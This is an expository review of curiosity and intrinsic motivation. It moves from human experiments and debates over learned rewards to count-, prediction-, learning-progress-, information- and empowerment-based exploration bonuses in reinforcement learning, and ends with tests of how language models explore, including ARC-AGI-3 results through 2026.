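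Curiosity was highest when the students were about half sure. With P as confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where 0 is a student's average curiosity and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The formula gives −0.49 for a student with no idea of the answer, 0.51 for one who is half sure and −0.88 for one who is certain. The peak is at a confidence of 46%. This supports the theory that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know, and that they need to know something before they notice the gap.

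When students read questions that made them more curious, the scans showed more activity in the left caudate, part of a region that also responds when people expect money. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that curiosity is the anticipation of a reward. The result was fairly weak on its own because the active area was small, the threshold for significance was lenient, and the nucleus accumbens, another area closely associated with reward, showed no effect. A later study by Gruber and colleagues, which *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reviews, found activity there and in a part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons.

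Behavioural evidence supports this. In another of Kang and colleagues' experiments, 10 students could spend scarce tokens to see an answer and 20 could wait for it, and both groups were more willing to do so when they were more curious. Curiosity also improved memory. Of 16 students who answered the questions outside the scanner, 12 came back 11 to 16 days later. Among the answers they had guessed wrong, they best recalled the ones they had been most curious about. *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* reports a similar effect in people who did not know the answers beforehand. They later recalled 63% of the answers they had been very curious about and 40% of the others.

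The monkeys that wanted to know in advance how much water they would get may have been savouring the prospect of a drink, but that does not explain why people want answers to trivia questions, which lead to nothing else. Still, overlapping brain activity does not show that curiosity is innate, because money activates the same region and people have to learn to value money.

Trivia questions are asked by someone else and hold a person's interest for only a few seconds. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied how people choose what to learn over a longer period. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the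 monster's appearance determined which food it liked, and the rule was harder to learn in some families than in others. In the fourth, the answer was random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 practice turns with each family, the players had 250 turns to use as they liked.

The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. Every player received one dollar, however well they did.

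| | Told to learn | No goal given |
|---|---|---|
| Turns spent on the easiest family | 21% | 33% |
| Turns spent on the second easiest | 19% | 21% |
| Turns spent on the hardest that could be learned | 23% | 22% |
| Turns spent on the random family | 37% | 23% |
| Players who mastered all three that could be learned | 88 of 196 (45%) | 52 of 186 (28%) |

More than a quarter of the players with no goal still mastered everything there was to learn, though they would have earned the same dollar by spending all 250 turns on the easiest family. The players with a goal learned more on average, but they spent over a third of their turns on monsters whose tastes nobody could predict. Ten and colleagues suggest that their instruction did not undermine motivation because it left people free to decide how to learn. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since every player had the same freedom.

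The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each player's choices. It assumed that a family's appeal depended on the player's recent success rate with it and on learning progress, which is how much that success rate had recently changed. A model with both fitted better than a model with either alone for 71% of the players who had a goal and 74% of those who did not. Of the players whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to low success rates. Seeking low success rates led people to the random family, where they could keep failing without improving.

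These results do not mean that people generally seek learning progress, because the average weight on it in the model was close to zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08). The weights varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of over 0.6. Some players were drawn to families on which they were improving, while others seem to have moved away from them. Poli, Meyer and Mars found a clearer tendency to seek learning progress in a different task, where people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose that people may also respond to progress that does not yet show in their performance (*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*).

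Ten and colleagues also required everyone to play all 250 turns, so their experiment is good evidence about which activities people choose when they have to do something, but weaker evidence about whether they would try to learn anything if left alone. Unlike Wild, the participants did not invent any goals.

### Are abstract goals secondary rewards?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that people differ in kind from a rat that works for a light because the light used to come before food.

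1. Natural selection gave people a short list of innate rewards, such as food, safety and status.
2. Something neutral becomes rewarding if it repeatedly comes before one of these.
3. It can pass its value on to other things, and people may go on wanting it after it has stopped leading to an innate reward.
4. People can generalise from several particular things they have learned to want to an abstract goal that covers them all.
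5. Every abstract goal gets its value in this way.

Animal experiments give good support to the claim that learned rewards can become valuable in themselves. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes one in which John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue meant sugar water, then made the sugar water repulsive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so they were not pressing it to get sugar. In work by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light meant food and then that a tone meant the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, so the learned reward further removed from the food depended less on the food's value.

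The step from cues to abstract goals has much less support. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and who comes to value respect for tradition in general. He acknowledges that this is speculation. He also rejects the idea that all abstract goals derive from bodily needs, because very young children show curiosity and seek out other people's company even when this brings no other benefit. He describes another way of acquiring goals, which is to adopt someone else's.

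Suppose a mathematician lives alone, publishes nothing and has worked on the same conjecture for twenty years. A sceptic about intrinsic motivation can say that solving problems became rewarding because teachers and parents once praised the mathematician for it. Real cases usually allow for a similar explanation. Grigori Perelman turned down a million dollars and the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, after proving the Poincaré conjecture, but he had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager. The hermit's twenty years of work are harder to explain, because learned rewards usually lose their power when nothing follows them, and the hermit has had no praise for decades and may have had very little success. The sceptic can reply that a reward that has faded in one setting may keep its value in others, or that the hermit still dreams of fame. With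 enough of these replies, the learned-reward theory can fit any life, so the hermit no longer counts as evidence for it.

Pretend play raises a different problem. A four-year-old decides that the carpet is the sea and that she must get her bear to the sofa before the sharks come. She has only just invented this goal, so reaching it has never led to food, safety or praise, yet she is delighted when the bear is safe. The sceptic could reply that her parents smile when she plays, or that reaching goals has so often led to something good that reaching any goal is now rewarding. The second reply concedes most of what Juechems and Summerfield claim, because it implies that the child makes saving the bear rewarding by adopting it as a goal. The only remaining question is whether she was born able to do this or learned it.

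*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that comes close to the child's situation. The experimenters showed people unfamiliar pictures and made some of the pictures goals. People learned by trial and error with these goal pictures in place of rewards, and the pictures produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. This is strong evidence that an outcome can become rewarding without any reward history of its own. It does not rule out the sceptic's general reply, because the people were following an experimenter's instructions, and following instructions has earned most people approval since childhood.

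A better test would let people choose a target from a set of unfamiliar pictures, with nobody checking whether they reached it, and then have them drop it and choose another. If value comes from adopting a goal, the first picture should become rewarding at once and stop being rewarding as soon as the person drops it. A learned association should build up over many trials and fade slowly. Evidence that people keep pursuing a goal after it stops bringing status would not distinguish the two views, because the rats in Parkinson's study also kept working for a cue that no longer predicted anything they wanted.

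Studies of early childhood could test whether children learn to enjoy reaching goals because adults reward them for it. If so, children whose parents ignore or discourage pretend play should do less of it, and enjoy it less, than children whose parents join in. If they invent just as many goals and pursue them just as eagerly, adult approval is probably not the source of their enjoyment.

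## Curiosity and control as computable rewards

A child can make saving a toy bear rewarding just by deciding to save it, but an engineer who wants a machine to explore has to give it a number to increase. Since 1990, researchers have proposed several such numbers that an agent can calculate from its own experience: how rarely it has visited a place, how wrong its predictions are, how much those predictions improve, how much its beliefs change, and how much it can control.

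These intrinsic rewards matter most where extrinsic reward is sparse, so an agent can act for a long time without receiving any. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, locked doors and keys. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that have led to reward, so an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. Most published agents averaged close to zero points in the game before 2016, when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues made substantial progress by rewarding novelty (*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*).

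### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If an agent is in a state for the Nth time, its bonus is

bonus = β / √N

where β is a constant that the designer chooses. With β set to 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In small worlds, mathematicians can prove a limit on how far an agent with this bonus will fall short of the best possible behaviour.

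With ten evenings left, the bonus would lead the diner to try the new restaurant. If this were the diner's hundredth meal at the familiar place, the familiar place would score 7 + 0.1 = 7.1 and the new one 6.5 + 1 = 7.5. But the scores would be the same on the last evening, when trying the new place is a mistake. The bonus replaces a calculation of what the information is worth, and it doesn't depend on how much time is left to use that information.

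Counting also breaks down in large worlds. Almost every screen of a video game differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculate from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

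N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 0.2 to 0.25 after one more sighting, the pseudo-count is 3, because 3 sightings in 15 have become 4 in 16. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high. A new screen has a somewhat higher pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. Researchers tested the idea on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew in line with the real number of crossings but stayed well below that number.

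Visit counts record how often the agent has been somewhere, but not whether there is anything to learn there. A room with a puzzle and a room where someone is tossing a coin earn the same bonus if the agent has visited them equally often.

### Rewarding wrong predictions

Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first agent rewarded for its own prediction errors to 1990. Such an agent has a world model, the part that predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. One way to measure the error is surprise:

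surprise = −log₂ p

Surprise is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose a box always shows the same symbol when the agent presses a button. The agent gives that symbol a probability of 0.5 before the first press, 0.8 before the second and 0.95 before the third. Its surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.32 and then to 0.07. Because the agent is rewarded for surprise, it seeks out whatever its model predicts badly. The model improves with the new data, and the reward fades until something else offers more. Schmidhuber called this decline in reward boredom.

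Now suppose the box tosses a coin that the agent already knows to be fair. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so every toss gives 1 bit of surprise. The reward never fades, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stays in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next picture. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) already describes the flaw. People may have a similar weakness. In Ten and colleagues' monster game, players who were told to learn spent more turns on the random family than on any other.

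Agents can also run into the problem without a television. The standard Atari test randomly repeats some of the agent's actions, to stop it from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so it kept earning reward there.

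*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) aims to remove noise before measuring prediction error. Its example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict how each leaf will move, but the movement doesn't affect it.

1. A network turns each screen s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called features. The researchers train it on pairs of successive screens, from which it must work out what action the agent took in between. Leaves are no help with this, so the network has no reason to represent them.
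2. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the current features and the action.
3. The agent's reward is the error of that prediction:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The hat marks the predicted features, the double bars mean the distance between the two lists, and η scales the reward. The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, based on the game Doom, that gave a reward only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it learned to reach it every time, while the same agent without curiosity never did. With static covering 40% of its view, the agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted the raw picture did much worse.

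The method works less well if the agent can affect the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually found the goal consistently. Features trained to reveal the agent's actions do little to prevent this, presumably because a change of channel is good evidence that the agent has just taken that action.

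### Random network distillation

A different solution is to have the agent predict something that is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, begin with a network f that has random weights, and never train it. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. They train a second network, f̂, to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the second network's error:

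i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small for screens like those the second network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the researchers trained the second network on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of one other digit, and tested it on new examples of that other digit. Its error fell as they added more examples of that digit to the training set.

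With the coin, the agent sees only two pictures, heads and tails. The bonus depends only on how unfamiliar the current picture is, so it falls close to zero once the second network has been trained on both often enough, even though nobody can predict the next toss.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too little data, randomness in the world, a model too limited to represent the answer, and a training process that fails to find it. Only too little data is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the error from randomness, because the untrained network always gives the same output for the same screen. It also removes the error from a limited model, because the trained network can be large enough to copy the untrained one. Static is still a harder case than the coin, because every picture of it is new. The bonus will fade only if the trained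 network can generalise from one picture of static to the next.

The drawback of this solution is that the bonus no longer measures how well the agent understands its environment. An agent could become familiar with every screen in a game without being able to predict what any button does.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own answer to the noisy-TV problem was to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions rather than their error. If eₙ is the agent's error on some event and eₙ₊₁ is its error on the same event after one more observation, then

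learning progress = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

If error is measured as surprise, the box that always shows the same symbol gives 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of progress, then 0.25. The known fair coin gives none, because the agent's surprise is 1 bit before and after every toss. Amayuelas and colleagues describe this as a shift from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand.

In Schmidhuber's system, an extra network estimated how reliable the world model was in each situation, and the agent was rewarded when the estimated reliability rose. He tested it in a simulated world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because random search spent much of its time where there was nothing to learn. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed the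 idea for robots. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes their classification, in which learning progress is a knowledge-based reward when it concerns how well the agent models its environment. Competence-based rewards depend on how well the agent can reach goals, and some agents use their progress in reaching goals to choose which ones to pursue.

Learning progress is hard to measure. The agent has to compare its predictions before and after each change to its world model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is a large network. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no practical way to measure learning progress.

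Learning progress can also be mismeasured. Suppose a network adjusts too much after each toss of the fair coin, so that after one head it gives heads a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Tested on the toss it has just seen, it appears to have improved by 0.14 bits, but its predictions have actually become slightly worse. If it adjusts too much after every toss, the coin will keep producing reward. Some designs therefore test the improvement on later observations. A network that forgets one thing while it learns another could also be rewarded twice for learning the same thing.

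### Information gain

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about what kind of world it is in. If P is the probability the agent gives to each possible world θ before the observation, and P′ the probability afterwards, then

information gain = Σ P′(θ) log₂ [P′(θ) / P(θ)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is biased, but not which way. It is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Before the first toss, the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises to 0.9, and the information gain is

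0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

Tails would give the same information gain. The surprise would also be one bit, because heads and tails were equally likely. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that average surprise is always the sum of the expected information gain and the randomness that would remain if the agent knew everything about the environment. Here that randomness is the other 0.47 bits. The expected information gain drops to 0.21 bits on the second toss and keeps falling towards zero as the agent becomes sure of the bias. Average surprise never falls below 0.47 bits, and this kind of remaining randomness is why an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a noisy television.

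The table compares the rewards on the three examples. The count-based reward uses β = 1 and treats each press of the button as one visit. Learning progress on the biased coin is the improvement in predicting the toss just seen, whose predicted probability rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

| Reward | Fair coin, known to be fair | Box that always shows the same symbol | Coin of unknown bias, first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
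| Visit count | 1, 0.71, 0.58, … | 1, 0.71, 0.58, … | 1 |
| Surprise | 1 bit every time | 1, 0.32, 0.07 bits | 1 bit |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.68, 0.25 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Information gain | 0 | Depends on the agent's beliefs, but falls towards 0 | 0.53 bits |

In theory, information gain is the best of these measures for an agent that only needs to learn about its environment. But to compute it exactly, the agent would have to keep a probability for every way the world might be. This is feasible when there are only two possible coins, but not in a video game, so programmers have to approximate information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that a model's in-context predictions cannot, in general, give an unbiased estimate of it.

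Information gain also shrinks too fast to be a reliable exploration bonus for an agent that has a task. Bellemare and colleagues show that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had already proved that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may stop exploring too soon. A bonus of 1/√N shrinks more slowly and does guarantee near-optimal behaviour in small worlds.

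### Empowerment

An agent can also be rewarded for what it is able to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, start from the observation that many things animals and people seek give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere better, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more of almost everything. They call their general measure of this empowerment. For a single action, it is

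empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information S′ provides about A. The agent's reward is the maximum of I over all the ways it could choose its actions. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the n-step version, which replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and uses the sensor reading at the end.

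When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. At a dead end, a robot can stay where it is or go back, so it has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. At a junction from which it can reach four states, it has 2 bits. If those four states looked identical to the robot's sensors, its empowerment would be zero, because only differences the agent can perceive count.

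An agent gets no empowerment reward for random outcomes either. If a television has four buttons and each brings up a random channel, the picture contains no information about which button the agent pressed, so the buttons give it 0 bits of empowerment.

Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a standard problem in control engineering, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. Engineers usually specify keeping the pole upright as the goal. They specified no goal and had the cart move towards states of higher empowerment, which was enough to balance the pole. A nearly upright pole gives the cart more outcomes to choose from than a fallen one, because the cart can still tip it either way.

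An agent's empowerment depends on how many steps ahead it looks. In an open grid, empowerment grows slowly with the number of steps, but it jumps once the agent looks far enough ahead to reach an object it can move. An object five steps away doesn't raise the empowerment of an agent that looks only two steps ahead. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because an agent with four actions has more than a million possible sequences of ten.

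Empowerment also gives an agent little reason to try anything new. The agent can't calculate its empowerment until it knows what its actions do, so it needs some other reason to find out. And a robot that has reached the junction has no reason to go down any of the corridors, because doing so would reduce its options.

### Adding a bonus to a task

Most designers want the agent to explore for the sake of a task. They usually train it on the weighted sum of rewards mentioned in the introduction:

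r = e + β · i

Here e is the task's reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β is the weight on i. Ideally, i leads the agent to the first task rewards and then fades, so that the agent is guided mainly by e.

If i does not fade, it can outweigh the task reward. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point every 20 steps by doing its task, or 0.05 points a step. It can instead watch the fair coin for 1 bit of surprise a step, which is worth 0.1 points when β is 0.1, so it does better to abandon the task permanently. A count bonus with the same weight falls to 0.05 on the fourth visit and keeps falling, so the agent loses only a little time. A smaller β would keep the agent on its task, but might make the bonus too small to lead it to a distant reward.

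The end of a game causes another difficulty. Burda and colleagues imagine a player attempting a dangerous jump towards what may be a secret room. If death ended all future bonuses, the jump would seem far too risky. But the player can start again and only has to replay familiar parts of the game. The researchers therefore counted future bonuses across games. They could not do the same with points, because an agent could then score near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

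Their agent learns two separate values, one for future points and one for future bonuses, and acts on their sum. Keeping the values separate also allows a different discount factor γ for each. Raising γ for points from 0.99 to 0.999, which gives distant points more weight, improved performance, but doing the same for bonuses made it worse.

Even so, the bonus affected how the agent played. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began taking risks, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. A bonus for rare screens is enough to produce behavior that might look like thrill-seeking to a spectator.

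The bonus was also too weak to make the agent plan far ahead. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player must open two final doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to leave two of the easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely finished the level.

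### What bonuses added in hard games

An agent acting at random in Montezuma's Revenge picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms, and its best run consistently scored 6,600 points. Two years later, Burda and colleagues compared their random network bonus with a bonus for prediction errors and with no bonus, using the same learning algorithm on six games with sparse rewards. The table gives the average scores for all three, and for Go-Explore, a later method that works differently.

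| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Go-Explore | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | 6,464 |

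The random network bonus greatly improved the agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye. It had little or no effect in the other three games, and no version of the agent found any positive reward in Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus for prediction errors did worse than the agent with no bonus, because it got stuck between two rooms.

Newer agents often combined a new bonus with longer training and better learning algorithms, so their scores do not show how much the bonus contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent, with 200 million frames of training for each. All the bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but the newer ones did no better than the 2016 pseudo-count, which reached about 5,000 points. On five of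 six hard games, the bonuses did no better than the usual method of occasionally taking a random action. On easier games they typically made no difference or did harm, which the researchers attribute to the bonus distorting the reward.

This is strong evidence that people had given the bonuses too much credit, but it doesn't establish the limits of what the bonuses can do. Burda and colleagues trained their agents for about ten times as many frames, and Ali Taïga and colleagues left out some of the techniques that had been critical to the earlier score. They also tuned the bonuses' settings only on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have put the bonuses at a disadvantage in the other games.

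Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that two problems, detachment and derailment, were bigger obstacles to exploration than the measure of novelty. Detachment occurs when an agent finds a promising area, uses up the novelty bonus on the way there, and then loses track of the area before exploring beyond it. Derailment occurs when an agent tries to return to a distant place while still taking exploratory actions, which throw it off course before it arrives.

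The Go-Explore method gives the agent no bonus for novelty. It keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached and the best route found to each, treating similar-looking screens as the same situation. The agent picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes up to 100 random actions from there, and adds anything new to the archive. In the main version, it returns by restoring a saved state of the game. Go-Explore then trains a network to follow the best routes reliably when the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions.

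*Go-Explore* (2019) reported a mean score of over 650,000 in Montezuma's Revenge when the researchers told the program which details of the screen mattered, such as the room number and the keys held. Ecoffet and colleagues later raised this to 1,731,645, well above the human record of 1.2 million. The program could restore saved games, a large advantage that a physical robot would not have. A version that had to play its way back to each situation scored 97,728 with the same hints, so saved games explain much of the highest score but not all of the improvement over earlier agents.

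Their experiment with a simulated robot arm tests more directly what a bonus lacks. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and the task gave a reward only for success. Go-Explore succeeded with all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus used the same groups of situations to decide what was new and trained for 50 times as many frames, but it never found the reward. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Both methods defined novelty the same way, so the difference must lie in how they used it.

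Novelty rewards still contributed to later successes. *Agent57* (2020) describes the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. The agent learns during training how strongly to favour novelty in each game, which addresses the problem of choosing one β for every task. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the agent's tests were easier than their own, because the games were mostly predictable.

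### Exploring with no score

Agents trained only on the random network bonus, with no task reward, found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21 of the 24. Four out of five runs also reached a best score of 6,700. Picking up a key earns points, but it also opens the way to rooms the agent has not seen.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. Agents using features learned by Pathak and colleagues' method outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, so an agent that seeks surprise also collects points. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game program broke down.

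The researchers hid the end of each game from the agents because that signal can reveal the task. In some games, rewarding an agent only for staying alive is enough to produce a high score. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because dying returned them to the start, which they could already predict.

These results reflect the design of games as much as the effects of curiosity. Designers reward players with new things to see, so seeking novelty tends to earn points. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it does not, and the curious agents did worse than random play.

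Pathak and colleagues also tested whether an agent learns to explore in general or only memorises one route, which is the difference between the two maze robots in the introduction. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It got more than 30% of the way through, but could not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, which looks similar, while agents trained only on that level covered 42 at best. On the second level, which is much darker, it covered 32, so what it had learned depended partly on how the first level looked.

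With more curiosity training on the second level, the agent's average distance rose to 466, higher than that of agents trained there from the start. On the third level, the same extra training reduced its average distance from 319 to 98. The agent kept reaching a point it could not get past, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its behaviour gradually deteriorated. The agent that had stopped training before the third level kept exploring there, because its weights were fixed and its behaviour no longer depended on the reward.

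## How language models explore and choose goals today

A language model in everyday use is much like the Super Mario agent that had stopped training. Any exploring it does comes from habits it formed during training and from the text in its context. Unlike the Mario agent, it was rewarded in training mostly for correct or well-liked answers. In 2026 the best models nevertheless became more efficient than the typical person at working out unfamiliar games. Models have been less impressive in tests of how much they explore when nothing requires it, but most of those tests used models from 2025.

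### Early tests of exploration skill

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate, and tries to collect as much as it can. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the harder version, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

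The models usually explored badly, often settling on one button early and never returning to the best one. A button that gives a reward 60% of the time gives nothing on its first press 40% of the time, so an agent that abandons a button after one failure will often miss the best one. The only combination of model and prompt that did well was GPT-4 asked to reason step by step and given a summary of each button's results. These models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do, but newer models still depend heavily on how their past results are presented to them.

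In the computer game Little Alchemy 2, players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine things two at a time to make up to 720 objects. Brändle and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 players in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023). The players looked for combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that were likely to lead to many further discoveries. A tool, for example, is more likely to do this than a sandwich. The researchers treat this preference as a form of empowerment, because such objects give a player more options. It disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, so the players must have been relying on what they knew about the real things.

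Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, had language models play the same game. Most of the models discovered less than people did. These models relied mainly on uncertainty, trying what they knew little about, and gave little weight to empowerment, or where a discovery might lead. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did better than people. Inside one model's network, the researchers found signs of uncertainty in the early layers and of empowerment only in later ones. They suggest that the weaker models settle on a choice before the later information can affect it. That explanation is speculative, but o1's result shows that language models can explore a large game well. The comparison tests the models' skill at exploring more than their tendency to explore, because the researchers told them to play,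 while the people had chosen to.

### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of games that an agent has to work out for itself. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the agent acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a square. The agent isn't told what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that general knowledge would be of little help. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to be a tutorial. To check that nobody could complete the later levels by luck, the foundation had programs play at random for a million steps.

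An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a single level, which has a maximum of 1:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

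Because of this scoring, ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent explores, not how inclined it is to explore. Each action an agent takes to learn something lowers its score unless it saves actions later, so an agent that explored for its own sake would lose points. The foundation includes goal-setting among the abilities the games require, but in these games that means working out a goal the designer built in. The people who provided the human baseline also had an outside reward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed.

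People solved all 135 games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, the best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* recounts the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also stayed below 1%. Most often, the models noticed what individual actions did but could not combine these observations into a working world model. In one game, Opus had learned by its sixth step that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never realised that it could combine them to copy the picture in the corner. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout, which ended its chances of progress.

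Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly over the summer, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept that reasoning and had old context summarised instead of cut off.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, it uses its developer's tools for managing context, which preserve its hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released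 on 4 December.

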